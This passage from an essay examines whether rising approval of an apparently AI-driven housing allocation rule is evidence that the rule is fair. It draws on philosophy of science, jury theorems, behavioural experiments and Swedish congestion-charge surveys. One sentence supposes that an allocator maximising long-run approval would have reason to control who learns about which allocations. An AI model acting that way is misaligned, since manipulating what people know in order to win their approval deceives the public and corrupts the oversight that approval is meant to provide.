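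The two camps barely differ over the housing list, because habituation enters both calculations through the same 0.8. Both have more trouble justifying that number. Statisticians can work out how often a thermometer sample would mislead them, but nobody has two-year approval figures for several hundred unfair housing rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general worry of this kind about Mayo's approach, that it becomes harder to apply as hypotheses become broader and more theoretical, and "the rule is unfair" is a very broad hypothesis.

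### Fitting the rule to the opinions, and the opinions to the rule

Severity explains much of the appeal of the older advice not to test a hypothesis on the data used to build it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) calls evidence use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it. Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows why use-novelty seems to matter. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and guesses the hundredth. Another writes down predictions for all 100 tosses in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most of us would trust only the second person about the last toss because, Maher argues, 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method.

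Some philosophers have gone further and said that evidence never supports a theory built to fit it. Ronald Giere argued that the facts used to build a theory had no chance of refuting it. In Colin Howson's counterexample, we draw a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white ones, replacing each after we draw it, and propose that the proportion of black tickets in the urn is close to the proportion we drew. The draws support this hypothesis very well, even though we built it from them.

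Mayo gives an even simpler case, in which a teacher adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students and announces the average. The announced figure would have fit the scores whatever they were, but it could not have fit them if it were false. In *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, Mayo (2008) describes the general procedure as using a rule to construct a hypothesis that fits the data, then counting the same data as support for it. She judges this procedure by whether it would readily have produced a false hypothesis.

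John Worrall, who did much to develop the idea of use-novelty, has a less strict version than Giere's. A theory usually has a core and some free parameters. The wave theory of light, for example, does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, so physicists can calculate it from the bright and dark fringes in a two-slit experiment. The fringes then support the completed theory only if something else already supports the core. Critics such as Jarrett Leplin complained that use-novelty makes evidence depend on what the theorist was thinking. Worrall answers that it matters whether the theory needed the data, which does not depend on anyone's intentions.

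The core of the housing formula is likewise the claim that a weighted sum of need and waiting time is a fair way to rank people, and w is the free parameter. A city that resets w to 0.46 because residents now favour that weight on average has good evidence about the average, for the same reason the teacher does. It has support for 0.46 as the fair weight only if it already has reason to think that a weighted sum is fair and that current opinion is the right guide to the weight. The survey gives no reason to believe either, and wouldn't even if the process had settled on a performatively stable weight.

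The rule against double use has critics. Steele and Werndl (2018), in *Model-selection theory*, use a case from climate science to argue that the usual intuitions about double use are too crude. Dellsén, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, argues that fitting a theory to existing data can have an advantage, since those data are less likely to have been manipulated. Cities should take this argument seriously, because an official who has already announced a rule has more motive to word the next questionnaire in its favor than one who is still choosing.

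The bigger difficulty for the housing case is that the 64 per cent is use-novel, because the city chose its weight two years before those answers existed and could not have fitted the rule to them. In Maher's example, this would make the answers a successful prediction. But suppose the person who predicted 99 tosses had also been tossing the coin, and had practised. The predictions would still be correct and made in advance, but they would no longer suggest any insight into coins. Use-novelty protects against a rule fitted to opinion, but a city with an influential allocator also needs protection against the allocator shaping opinion to fit the rule. If the city retunes the weight after every survey, it needs both protections.

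Officials may defend the later figure by discarding the earlier one, on the grounds that residents at launch did not understand the rule. Discarding data is sometimes legitimate. One set of photographs from the 1919 eclipse seemed to contradict Einstein's prediction about the bending of starlight, and physicists discarded it because the sun's heat had damaged a mirror. Mayo defends their decision, although Robert Hudson has questioned how good their reasons were. Disliking the earlier figure isn't reason enough to discard it, so the city would need evidence that it was unreliable, such as a record showing that most critics at launch had described the formula wrongly.

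### A thousand answers with one cause

Surveying more people can help the city make up for weak answers if the respondents' errors are unrelated, because those errors cancel out, but it doesn't remove errors caused by an influence that reaches everyone.

Imagine many cities with equally fair rules. Approval will still vary from one to another because of things that everyone in a city shares, such as a friendly local newspaper or the sheer length of time the rule has been running. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the fraction of all variation in individual answers that comes from these shared differences. If n people answer, their average is as steady as the average of

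n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

people with nothing in common. For 1,000 people and an illustrative correlation of 0.2, that is 1,000 divided by 200.8, or about 5. A hundred people would be worth 4.8, and a million would still be worth 5, because the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ.

The survey still measures what residents think to within about three points. The figure of five applies when someone uses their opinions as evidence about the rule, because the average also reflects whatever influence the residents shared. If approval averages about 50 per cent across the cities, a correlation of 0.2 means that shared influences typically move a city's figure by about 22 points, nearly as much as the rise from 40 to 64 per cent.

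Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the best-known argument for trusting the judgment of large groups, depends on the same condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes a majority vote between two options, with assumptions about the voters' competence and independence. If each voter is right with probability 0.6 and their errors are unrelated, the majority in a group of 5 is right 68 per cent of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is wrong less than once in a billion votes.

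A modest amount of deference can make the majority wrong, however many people the city asks. Suppose the housing rule is unfair and 60 per cent of residents would say so if left to themselves. Suppose also that some fraction of residents, critics and supporters alike, will call any rule fair once it is in force. If that fraction is more than one in six, fewer than half of all residents will still call the rule unfair. If it is 40 per cent, approval rises from 40 to 64 per cent, which matches the city's own figures. An unfair rule would therefore produce those figures if two residents in five deferred to it, though other mechanisms would produce them too.

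In *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, Dietrich represents such situations as a network of causes behind people's votes. Causes can be private or common, and some are evidential, meaning they bear on the right answer. A published count of families still sleeping in shelters is a common cause that bears on fairness. The fact that the rule is in force is also a common cause, but it has very little bearing on fairness, except perhaps that a careful city would not have picked a terrible rule. Shared evidence also shrinks the effective sample, so a thousand people who have all read the same report provide less information than their number suggests, though their opinions at least respond to something relevant.

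Dietrich's solution is to assume independence only after fixing all the common causes. Once we hold constant the newspaper, the report and the fact that the rule is in force, the remaining differences between residents may well be unrelated. But competence then becomes harder to assume, since residents who are good judges in general may do worse than chance when the shared circumstances mislead them. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a fundamental tension between assuming independence and assuming competence. In the city, a thousand people could reason separately and still all be misled by the same circumstances.

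### Prophecies and equilibria

Two ideas in social science can be confused with the city's problem. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, coined that phrase for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His illustration, as *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) recounts, was a bank run, and his main application was racial discrimination. If depositors wrongly believe that a sound bank is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money, the bank does fail.

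"Residents find the rule fair" could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. It was false at launch, but it became true if the city announced it anyway and residents came to agree partly because of the announcement. Unless fairness is nothing more than acceptance, though, residents can come to believe that the rule is fair without making it so. In the bank run, the belief changes the fact it is about, whereas the city's rule changes the opinions used as evidence of its fairness and may not change whether it is fair.

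Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, define a self-confirming equilibrium as a situation in which each player responds as well as possible to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in the game. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can still be false, and the players have no occasion to discover the mistake. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, discuss a policy maker with false beliefs of this sort, which they call "superstitions". A city that has only used 0.7 might be convinced that residents would revolt under 0.5. Residents might be content with 0.5, but the city avoids it because of its belief and so never finds out.

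The city may well have such superstitions, and it could correct them by trying other weights, but its reasoning about fairness would still be circular. Suppose it ran every weight from 0 to 1 for two years each and found 64 per cent approval every time. Even with no false beliefs left about how residents respond to any weight, it would still have no idea which weight was fair.

### What independence requires

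Requiring that deployment make no difference to the opinions used as evidence would exclude residents who changed their minds because they found out how the list works, and their opinions may be the best ones the city has. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish four notions of independent opinion and argue that the right one depends on how people's opinions come about. For the housing list, the definition of independence has to allow deployment to influence opinions through relevant facts, but not in any other way.

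An opinion about a rule is independent of the rule's deployment if the person would have been just as likely to hold it, knowing the same facts about the rule and its effects, had the rule not been in force. In symbols,

P(A | K, in force) = P(A | K, not in force),

where A is the person's approval and K is what they know about how the rule works and what it does to people. Someone might have learned K by living under the rule or by reading about a trial in another city. Habituation and resignation both break the equation, because they add approval without adding anything to K.

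An opinion can satisfy the equation and still be poor evidence. A man abroad who calls every housing rule fair satisfies it perfectly, but his likelihood ratio is 1, so his opinion is no evidence that a particular rule is fair. Deployment can also distort K. If the city's press office publicises every family who gets a flat and never mentions those still waiting, residents may reason flawlessly from facts the city selected. So the facts in K have to be accurate and reasonably complete on the points that bear on fairness. If the city set the weight to match these same opinions, their agreement with the weight is no further evidence for it, however independent the opinions were when the city collected them.

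Opinions vary in how independent they are of the allocator because people vary in how much they have been exposed to its influence. Boris's sister hears about the list every Sunday, while someone in the next town may have seen one article about it, and either of them may have shifted a little or a lot. Philosophers of science also treat novelty as a matter of degree. In Mario Alai's account, for instance, a fact's novelty depends on how improbable it was beforehand and how different it is from the data behind the theory.

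We can use the earlier figures to see how much partial independence weakens the evidence. We start with the survey before launch, with its probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, and assume that habituation produces majorities for some of the rules that would otherwise have failed to win one. We also assume that this share is the same for fair and unfair rules.

| Share of failures turned into majorities | Chance of a majority if fair | Chance of a majority if unfair | A majority moves 0.5 to | No majority moves 0.5 to |
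| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| A quarter | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Half | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Three quarters | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | cannot happen |

The last column stays at 0.27 because even-handed habituation makes failures rarer without changing how strongly each one counts against a rule. The pair used earlier, 0.9 and 0.8, gave 0.33 because it rescues unfair rules slightly more often than fair ones. A majority loses value as evidence fastest when habituation is just beginning. When habituation rescues only a quarter of the failures, a majority moves 0.5 to 0.66 instead of 0.78, so a survey of people with only slight exposure can be much weaker evidence than a survey of people with none.

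## Experiments on experience and fairness views

In 1986 Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler proposed that people judge a price, wage or rent against a reference, usually the most recent one from the same firm. They wrote that terms people at first find unfair "may in time acquire the status of a reference transaction". If people judge an allocator's fairness rules the same way, a housing weight of 0.3 that outraged residents at launch could become the standard they use to judge the next weight. Laboratory experiments can test this more cleanly than a city can, because researchers can randomly assign people to different terms. Most of these experiments involve prices and wages and no AI system, so they apply to AI allocators only by analogy.

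### A harsh market and a generous one

For *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky (2018) ran three experiments with 444 subjects in total, mostly students in Zurich. In their games, a proposer offers to divide 100 chips with a responder, who can accept or reject the offer. If the responder accepts, both exchange their chips for money. Each chip is worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal split of the money would give the responder 75 chips.

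The researchers randomly assigned each subject to one of two markets for the first 15 rounds. In the generous market, two proposers competed for a single responder, and their offers averaged 78 chips. In the harsh market, two responders competed for a single proposer, and offers averaged 31 chips.

After the competition ended, everyone played the ultimatum game for another 15 rounds. In this game, one proposer makes an offer to one responder, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Before seeing the offer, each responder set a binding minimum number of chips they would accept. Although responders from both markets now faced the same game, in the first round the average minimum was 36 chips among those from the harsh market and 49 among those from the generous market, which is 36 per cent higher.

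Herz and Taubinsky's estimates allow a rough check on the housing model's invented figure of 60 per cent for how far exposure moves opinion. In one of their models, the share of the money that a person feels entitled to is

r = 0.54 × ½ + 0.33 × s + 0.13 × p,

where s is the average share the person has seen proposers offer and p is the average share they have received themselves. An equal split keeps 54 per cent of the weight and experience gets the other 46. This has the same form as the version of the housing model in which the old opinion persists. With 46 per cent in place of 60, residents under a weight of 0.3 would on average favour 0.52 and not 0.46. An hour of trading chips is a poor guide to two years of housing policy, but the invented figure was at least not absurd.

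Everyone in the experiment had been in a market before playing the ultimatum game, so the 13-chip difference between the two groups could mean that the harsh market lowered people's demands, that the generous market raised them, or both. This gap matters for the city because only the first effect would show people coming to accept terms they had found unfair.

### Watching others and getting paid

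Responders in the generous market both saw high offers and earned good money, so the first experiment can't show which of the two changed their standard. Herz and Taubinsky ran two more experiments to separate these effects. In the second, subjects switched roles after the first 15 rounds. Former proposers from the generous market had seen high offers but earned little, because competition had forced them to give most of the money away. In the third, subjects kept their roles, but after every round everyone learned the average offers in both markets, so they had all seen the same offers and differed only in what they had received.

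An increase of 10 percentage points in the average share a person had seen offered raised their first threshold by about 2.6 chips, and the same increase in the average share they had personally received raised it by about 1.3. The researchers attribute 50 to 75 per cent of the effect of experience to observation and the rest to personal payoffs. The effect of observation was larger at first but faded, and was no longer statistically significant after the eighth round. The effect of personal payoffs stayed fairly stable.

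So Boris's sister may be adjusting her standards almost as much as he is. But the evidence is indirect, because every subject who observed offers was also playing in one of the markets and expected to earn something, whereas she has never applied for a flat.

Herz and Taubinsky see commercial uses for their results. A seller who charges a high price today may make customers more willing to accept one tomorrow. A seller who charges customers different prices should hide this from those who pay the most and advertise it to those who pay the least. An allocator that maximised long-run approval would have similar reasons to control who learns about which allocations.

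The researchers also tested several explanations in which fairness plays no part:

- Subjects might have expected the old offers to continue. But they knew the rules of the new game, and a rational player would not have based expectations about it on a market that no longer existed.
- People might get used to a level of income and dislike falling below it. This predicts the opposite of what happened, since subjects used to high earnings would find a payoff of zero especially painful and would refuse fewer offers.
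- Subjects might have started from whatever number was in their heads and adjusted it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Anchoring can't explain the effect of personal payoffs. It also implies that subjects in the third experiment, who saw the other market's offers while still trading in their own, should have traded differently from subjects who never saw them. They didn't.
- Subjects might simply have repeated whatever had paid off. But a payoff-based habit can't come from watching, and responders who had been accepting or refusing offers now had to do something new, which was to name a threshold.

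The two remaining explanations are that the markets changed what people considered a fair share, or that they changed how much people cared about fairness compared with money. Naive expectations, the unfounded assumption that the future will resemble the past, could also explain some of the effect of observation.

### When the terms change back

*What Makes a Price Fair?* is inconsistent about how long the difference lasted. Its introduction reports a loss of about half over the 15 rounds of the ultimatum game, while its results section describes a slight decline from 13 chips to about 10. The estimated trend, a loss of 0.44 chips per round, agrees better with the introduction. A loss of roughly half is also what we would expect if people averaged all their experience, because by the last round the markets made up about half of it. In that case, new terms would gradually weaken the influence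 of old ones but never quite eliminate it.

Competition set the terms in these markets, but in the city an authority sets them, as in the minimum wage experiment in *Fairness Perceptions and Reservation Wages* (Falk, Fehr and Zehnder, 2006). They ran ten sessions, each with six students playing firms and eighteen playing workers. In each round a firm could offer a wage to three workers, and each worker stated in advance the lowest wage they would accept (their reservation wage). Anyone who refused earned nothing in that round. Five sessions had no minimum wage for 15 rounds, then a minimum of 220 points for another 15. In the other five, the minimum wage came first and was then removed.

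In the sessions that began without a minimum wage, only 9 per cent of reservation wages were 220 or higher. After the minimum was introduced, 49 per cent were above 220, so many workers were refusing a wage that would have seemed generous earlier in the experiment. In sessions where a minimum wage was removed, the median reservation wage afterwards was 200, compared with 150 in the sessions that had not yet had one. Firms also paid more, 213 on average compared with 188. Workers may give a firm no credit for paying what the law requires, but that can't fully explain their higher demands, because removing the law did not return those demands to their old level.

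The mean rose from 145 to 157, much less than the median, and the difference was not statistically significant. After the removal, more workers demanded at least 200 (52 per cent, compared with 28), but more would also accept less than 30 (17 per cent, compared with 10). Falk and colleagues prefer the median because a firm rarely met one of the few workers with very low demands. That is a good reason if the aim is to explain wages, but it is less convincing if the aim is to study fairness views, because those workers also have views about what is fair.

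Part of the difference may also come from having played for longer. The "before" figures come from the first 15 rounds of some sessions and the "after" figures from the last 15 rounds of others, and no session ran for 30 rounds without a minimum wage for comparison. Herz and Taubinsky's design avoids this problem because both of their groups had played 15 rounds before the researchers compared them.

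Falk and colleagues then ran two sessions in which 220 was only a guideline that firms could ignore. The mean reservation wage still rose from 115 to 154. The average wage rose from 175 to 206, an increase of 31 points, compared with 50 under the binding minimum. Almost nobody demanded more than 220 under the guideline, whereas nearly half did under the law.

Herz and Taubinsky think the subjects may have inferred what was appropriate from the experimenter's number. Residents could reasonably do the same with a city's weight if they believe officials chose it carefully, but then their approval would not independently support the officials' choice.

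In both experiments, the shift only partly faded. How much would fade in a city is unknown, because the longest of these experiments took about two hours.

### Before anyone has lived under the rule

Opinion can shift earlier than the preceding evidence suggests. Psychologists have long made two conflicting predictions about how people respond when someone restricts their freedom. People may rationalise the restriction by finding reasons to like it, or they may show reactance, resisting the restriction and valuing the lost freedom more than before. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suggested that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

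In the first study, 76 undergraduates read that experts considered lower speed limits in cities safer. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third group read that the law would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the change was certain liked it more, and those told it was only likely liked it less. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance in the whole sample. Both differences were clear among students who drove often, but neither appeared among those who rarely drove.

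The students might have reasonably inferred that a law certain to pass presumably has few opponents and may be a good law. A second study, with 258 Americans, tested this by describing a ban on using a phone while driving, either in the United States or in India. The inference would be equally reasonable for both countries, but only the American ban would restrict the participants. When the American ban was certain, participants attached less importance to using a phone while driving than those who read about the same ban in India, but they attached more when it was only likely. There was no detectable difference between "very likely" and "somewhat likely" bans, so a small doubt seems enough to provoke resistance.

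Nobody in either study had lived under the restriction. Their views changed because of a sentence or two about whether it would happen, which makes the city's baseline survey, taken just before the first flats changed hands, harder to interpret. If many residents thought the council might still back down, resistance may have lowered the approval they reported, and some of the later rise to 64 per cent is just the end of that resistance. If they already considered the matter closed, rationalisation may have begun before the survey, and the 40 per cent baseline is too high. Asking residents how likely they think the rule is to survive would help distinguish these cases.

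The studies also complicate the prediction about Boris's sister. Laurin and colleagues found effects only among people whom the restriction would affect, while Herz and Taubinsky found that watching mattered at least as much as receiving. The results are compatible if watching changes people's standards only when they have something at stake. A resident who might need a flat one day has a small stake, and a homeowner with no interest in the list has hardly any. Laurin's participants read hypothetical scenarios online, so the results show how people react to news of a policy. Laurin later turned to field studies of real policies.

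### Learning what a rule does for you

Experience can also change votes without changing anyone's idea of fairness. *Learning to accept welfare‑enhancing policies* (2020) describes a laboratory game in which six players choose between two routes and slow each other down. The researchers introduced a toll and had the players vote on it before, during and after they experienced congestion and the toll. They varied how much of the revenue the players got back and how much information the players had before the final vote. The toll reduced congestion. Some players at first voted against their financial interest, but after experiencing the toll, a majority voted for whichever option paid them more.

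Unlike people who merely got used to the toll, these players had learned something true. Someone who feared losing money and then found that the refund exceeded the charge has a good reason to change their vote, but that reason concerns their own finances. If most residents of the invented city found that a weight of 0.7 suited them, approval would rise for the same reason, and it would rise just as much if the rule suited the majority at the expense of the few people sleeping in shelters. The players' general worldviews also predicted some of the votes and when people came to accept or reject the toll, so money was not the only influence.

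An algorithm often gives people a score as well as a share, and the score can also influence them. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) studied how 566 people reacted to such scores. Each played a borrower in a game with an investor who had 10 units of money. If the investor lent them, the borrower received 30 and could return any amount, including nothing. A machine-learning model used the borrower's questionnaire answers to predict whether they would return more than 10. Each borrower decided in advance how much to repay under each prediction.

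Borrowers returned an average of 12.15 units when they were told of no prediction, 13.45 when they knew the investor had seen a favourable one, and 9.13 when they knew the investor had seen an unfavourable one and lent the money anyway. The change came mostly from people whose predictions were wrong. Among those whose questionnaires suggested that they would normally repay generously, an unfavourable prediction cut the average from 13.73 to 9.49. Correct predictions had no significant effect. The model was 19 per cent more accurate when borrowers knew their predictions and knew that investors had seen them. This is performative prediction on a small scale, since incorrect predictions led people to behave more as predicted.

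The predictions also changed how much borrowers thought the investor expected back, from about 12.6 units without a prediction to 5.8 after an unfavourable one that the investor had seen. Once Bauer and Gill took these beliefs into account, the effect of the predictions on repayment almost disappeared, which suggests that borrowers adjusted to what they thought others expected of them. The source of the prediction also mattered in one case. Borrowers repaid 12.03 units after an unfavourable prediction from human experts, compared with 9.13 after one from the algorithm. They believed that investors trusted experts more than machines, so they may have seen lending against the experts' advice as a kindness that deserved a return.

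None of this measures fairness views, and each borrower met the algorithm only once, but it does suggest another way an allocator could influence the people who judge it. When Boris learns that the system has scored his need at 0.4, he may conclude that other people would not expect him to ask for more. If he then calls the rule fair, he may be reporting what he thinks they expect. To find out, an experiment would have to ask about fairness directly, preferably after many rounds of allocation and with some scores deliberately wrong.

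### A lower threshold or a lower standard

Herz and Taubinsky's experiments used random assignment, which gives them a great advantage over any evidence the city has. The two groups differed only by chance before the first round, so the markets caused the later difference in thresholds. Someone who doubts that exposure can change what people accept would have to dispute the statistics, which come from 75 responders in the first experiment and 222 in all three.

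An obvious objection is that little was at stake. Subjects in the first experiment went home with about 42 dollars on average, and losing a few chips matters far less than losing a flat. Falk and colleagues respond by citing experiments in which fairness still affected behaviour when the stakes were as high as three months' income. Those experiments support the claim that people care about fairness when the stakes are high, but they don't show that an hour's experience would change people's standards in such cases. Someone waiting for a home has much more reason than a student to hold on to a conviction about who should come first. On the other hand, two years is much longer than an hour, and in that time habits may deepen, or residents may reconsider and change their minds again.

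A more serious difficulty is what a threshold measures. Refusing an offer costs the responder money, so a low threshold can mean that they consider a low offer fair, or that they consider it unfair and no longer think it worth paying to protest. Herz and Taubinsky's model makes the ambiguity precise. Let r be the share of the total money that a responder feels entitled to, and β the strength of their dislike of getting less. An offer of x chips is worth x to the responder and 3 × (100 − x) to the proposer, which makes 300 − 2x in total. The responder accepts if the money outweighs the grievance:

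x ≥ β × [r × (300 − 2x) − x].

Solving for x gives the lowest acceptable offer, 300βr / (1 + β + 2βr). The researchers estimated the model twice, first letting only r differ between the groups and then only β.

| What the market changed | Group | Fair share r | Dislike of unfairness β | Lowest acceptable offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The standard | Harsh market | 0.4 | 0.67 | 36 |
| The standard | Generous market | 0.6 | 0.67 | 49 |
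| The willingness to protest | Harsh market | 0.5 | 0.46 | 36 |
| The willingness to protest | Generous market | 0.5 | 0.94 | 49 |

Both versions reproduce the observed thresholds, and the researchers acknowledge that their data can't show which is right. In the first, people from the harsh market have come to think that 40 per cent is a fair share. In the second, they still think that half is fair but care about it only half as much as people from the generous market, which makes them a lot like Boris after his two council meetings.

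Resignation would be a little odd here. Refusing an offer was mostly futile in the harsh market, because the other responder would usually accept it, but in the ultimatum game a refusal always left the proposer with nothing. The subjects knew this because they had answered test questions about the new rules. But people do carry defeat from one situation into the next, and the data do not rule it out. Resignation does not explain most of the minimum-wage result, where the typical worker became more demanding and risked wages by refusing offers. It might explain the extra workers who would accept almost anything after the law was removed.

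A follow-up could distinguish the two versions by asking responders from the harsh market how two strangers should divide the money. Responders who had only stopped protesting would still recommend an equal split, since recommending one costs them no money. Those whose standard of fairness had fallen would recommend less for the stranger in the responder's position.

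## Surveys before and after a rule takes effect

The invented housing city asked residents for their opinion before anyone had lived under the rule, which gives it a baseline that Herz and Taubinsky lacked. Approval was 40 per cent then and is 64 per cent now, so the city can say that approval rose by 24 points. What else the city can learn from the baseline depends on when it asked, what it asked, and what else happened over the two years. Some of the best-documented surveys of this kind concern road charges in Sweden.

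### Road charges as an analogy

Stockholm has charged drivers for crossing into or out of its inner city since 2006, with one interruption, and Gothenburg introduced a similar charge in 2013. The charge influences who uses scarce road space at rush hour. According to *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017), cameras read number plates and the system bills each car's owner at published rates, which in Stockholm originally ranged from 1 euro at quiet times to 2 euros at the peak. Many people called the charge unfair at first. Opponents said that poor people could no longer afford to travel and that motorists were already paying their share.

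An AI allocator like the city's differs from a congestion charge in several ways. It estimates something about each applicant and can get it wrong without anyone noticing, whereas a driver can check a tariff against a clock. Drivers can take the bus or leave an hour later, but Boris has no similar way to avoid the housing list. The charge also rations by willingness to pay, which people may dislike for reasons unrelated to need or queues. And Stockholm's traffic fell immediately, while a housing rule may take years to show results. The Swedish evidence is therefore probably a better guide to how people react once a rule is in force than to how they would discover its faults. Most of the surveys also asked whether people supported the charge, which is not quite the same as asking whether it was fair.

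### Stockholm from 2004 to 2011

Stockholm's mayor had promised voters that there would be no road tolls, but the Green Party demanded a trial of a congestion charge in return for supporting a national government. The trial began in January 2006. Traffic into and out of the inner city fell by about 22 per cent and congestion by 30 to 50 per cent.

*The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charges. Five appear below. In the sixth, from 2010, 67 per cent were in favour, excluding undecided people.

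| Survey | Charges in force | Yes | No | Don't know | Yes, leaving out "don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2004 | No | 38% | 50% | 11% | 43% |
| 2005 | No | 30% | 59% | 10% | 34% |
| April 2006 | Yes | 48% | 43% | 8% | 53% |
| December 2007 | Yes | 52% | 28% | 19% | 65% |
| 2011 | Yes | 57% | 27% | 15% | 68% |

Two thirds against became two thirds in favour. But the last column, which is the one people usually quote, hides a difference between the two big jumps. From 2005 to 2006, the share saying yes rose by 18 points. From 2006 to 2007 it rose by only 4, while the share saying no fell by 15 and the undecided more than doubled. "Certainly no" dropped from 35 to 16 per cent, and "certainly yes" dropped too, from 32 to 26. So the second jump looks less like conversion than like people losing interest in the argument. (The 2007 survey also covered only the city of Stockholm,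 where support usually ran about 3 points higher than in the surrounding county, so some of the 12-point jump comes from the change of area.)

Eliasson finds little evidence for the popular explanation that support rose because people saw the traffic clear. Belief in the charges' benefits rose modestly in 2006, stayed level in 2007, and by 2010 and 2011 had fallen back to roughly its 2004 level, although support stayed high. Among people who expected or saw "some benefits", support rose from 35 to 77 per cent. Even among those who said the charges had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

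To test the explanation more formally, Eliasson sorted respondents into 12 groups by what they believed about the charges and how much the charges affected them. He then fixed each group's support at its 2004 level and let only the sizes of the groups change. The same method would work for the housing list. Suppose that at launch half the residents believed the rule would get families out of shelters. If 60 per cent of the believers and 20 per cent of the rest called it fair, that gives the baseline of 40 per cent. Two years later, 60 per cent believe it. If approval within each group had stayed the same, the total would now be 44 per cent. Changed beliefs would therefore explain 4 of the 24 points, and the other 20 would come from changes in approval within the groups. Most of the change in Stockholm also happened within groups.

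Self-interest doesn't explain the rise in support any better. Drivers who often paid the charge always supported it least, but their support also rose, from 15 to 53 per cent. Support among people without a car followed the same pattern but was higher throughout.

Other things changed besides exposure to the charge. Once the trial began, the share of newspaper articles with a positive angle rose from 3 to 42 per cent. After the referendum, a centre-right government that had opposed the charges agreed to bring them back and spend the revenue on a new bypass, and soon no party wanted to abolish them. Eliasson thinks such events mattered a great deal. In his account, few people start with a firm opinion about road pricing, so they base one on their views about a familiar issue such as taxes or the environment. He thinks that once the political quarrel ended, people could judge the charge as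 routine traffic management. A comparison of 2005 with 2011 includes the effects of all these changes, and having a baseline does not separate them from the effect of living with the charge.

### Why recollection is no substitute

A city that didn't survey residents before launch can't make up for it by asking them afterwards what they used to think, as Stockholm's surveys show.

In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents were supporters who said they had become more positive that year. In the 2007 survey, only 13 per cent remembered becoming more positive during the same period. That figure is even below the 19-point rise in intended yes votes between 2005 and 2006, which counts only net movement from one side to the other. The two surveys reached different people, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Eliasson notes that people tend to forget they ever held another opinion, a pattern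 voting researchers know well.

Drivers also misremembered how much they had changed their habits. Their accounts implied 5 to 10 per cent fewer car trips into and out of the inner city, but private trips actually fell by around 30 per cent.

If residents of the housing city forgot their change of mind at the same rate, they would report a rise of about 11 points instead of 24. The city would then put its baseline at 53 per cent and conclude that a majority had found the rule fair all along. Asking more people wouldn't help, because the errors all shift the estimate towards present opinion. Recollection is least reliable when the rule has changed many minds without people noticing, which is when the city needs it.

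### Opinion while the charges were off

Stockholm switched the charges off at the end of July 2006 and brought them back in August 2007. This is close to the test proposed earlier for the housing list, in which a district returns to its old weight to see whether opinion also returns. If people simply favoured whatever was in force, support should have dropped during those twelve months.

None of the six surveys was taken while the charges were suspended, but a referendum and a poll were held in that period. In the referendum of September 2006, seven weeks after the cameras stopped charging, 53 per cent voted to keep the charges, the same share as in the April survey. In a March 2007 poll of 1,021 people, 67 per cent thought it good that the government had decided to reintroduce them (Varone 2007, *Swedish Support for Congestion Charge at All Time High*, citing the Swedish press).

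So support did not return to its old level, which suggests that at least part of the shift was lasting. The March figure calls for some caution because it measured approval of a government decision that honoured a referendum, and someone who had voted no could sincerely approve of that. People also knew by then that the charges were coming back. Laurin and colleagues' experiments suggest that people can start to view a restriction more favourably before it takes effect if they regard it as certain, so respondents may have treated the charges as the existing arrangement even while driving for free.

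### Gothenburg and the case for status quo bias

Before Gothenburg's congestion charge began in January 2013, researchers had time to design a survey specifically to find out why opinion changes. For *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2016), Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton sent out a postal questionnaire before the launch and another after it. They examined whether the benefits and costs had differed from what people expected, how people viewed the use of the revenue, whether people had come to see the charge as a different kind of issue, and whether their attitudes to the environment, equity, taxes and pricing had changed. A belief can account for a rise in support only if it is connected with support and also changed between the two surveys, so asking twice lets researchers rule out beliefs that stayed the same, even those that strongly divide supporters from opponents.

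Some of these factors contributed a little, but Börjesson and colleagues conclude that the main cause was status quo bias, the tendency to favour an arrangement because it already exists. None of the change came from benefits being larger than people had anticipated. Hess and Börjesson (2019), using data from four cities, likewise attribute the usual rise mainly to "status quo acceptance" rather than to changed attitudes or a gap between anticipated and experienced self-interest.

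Gothenburg may be an unusually hard place to find people who were pleasantly surprised by a rule's results. It started with less congestion than Stockholm, its traffic fell by about 12 per cent compared with Stockholm's 20, and journeys became faster in a much smaller part of its road network. A rule with more striking results could still win people over because of them.

Status quo bias is also difficult to measure directly. A questionnaire can ask whether journeys got shorter, but few people would say that they like the charge because it already exists. If researchers attribute whatever the measured beliefs don't explain to status quo bias, they will also count resignation, boredom, and anything else the questionnaire left out. Separating bias from resignation or boredom matters less for the housing city, since none of the three is a reason to think the rule is fair. But researchers would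 also count a good reason as bias if the questionnaire didn't measure it.

The main evidence on the other side comes from Stockholm. Schuitema, Steg and Forward (2010), in *Explaining differences in acceptability before and acceptance after the implementation*, surveyed people before and after the 2006 congestion-charge trial. Afterwards, respondents thought the charge had reduced congestion, pollution and parking problems more than they had expected, and had cost them less than they had expected. Schuitema and colleagues conclude that acceptance rose because people experienced these benefits.

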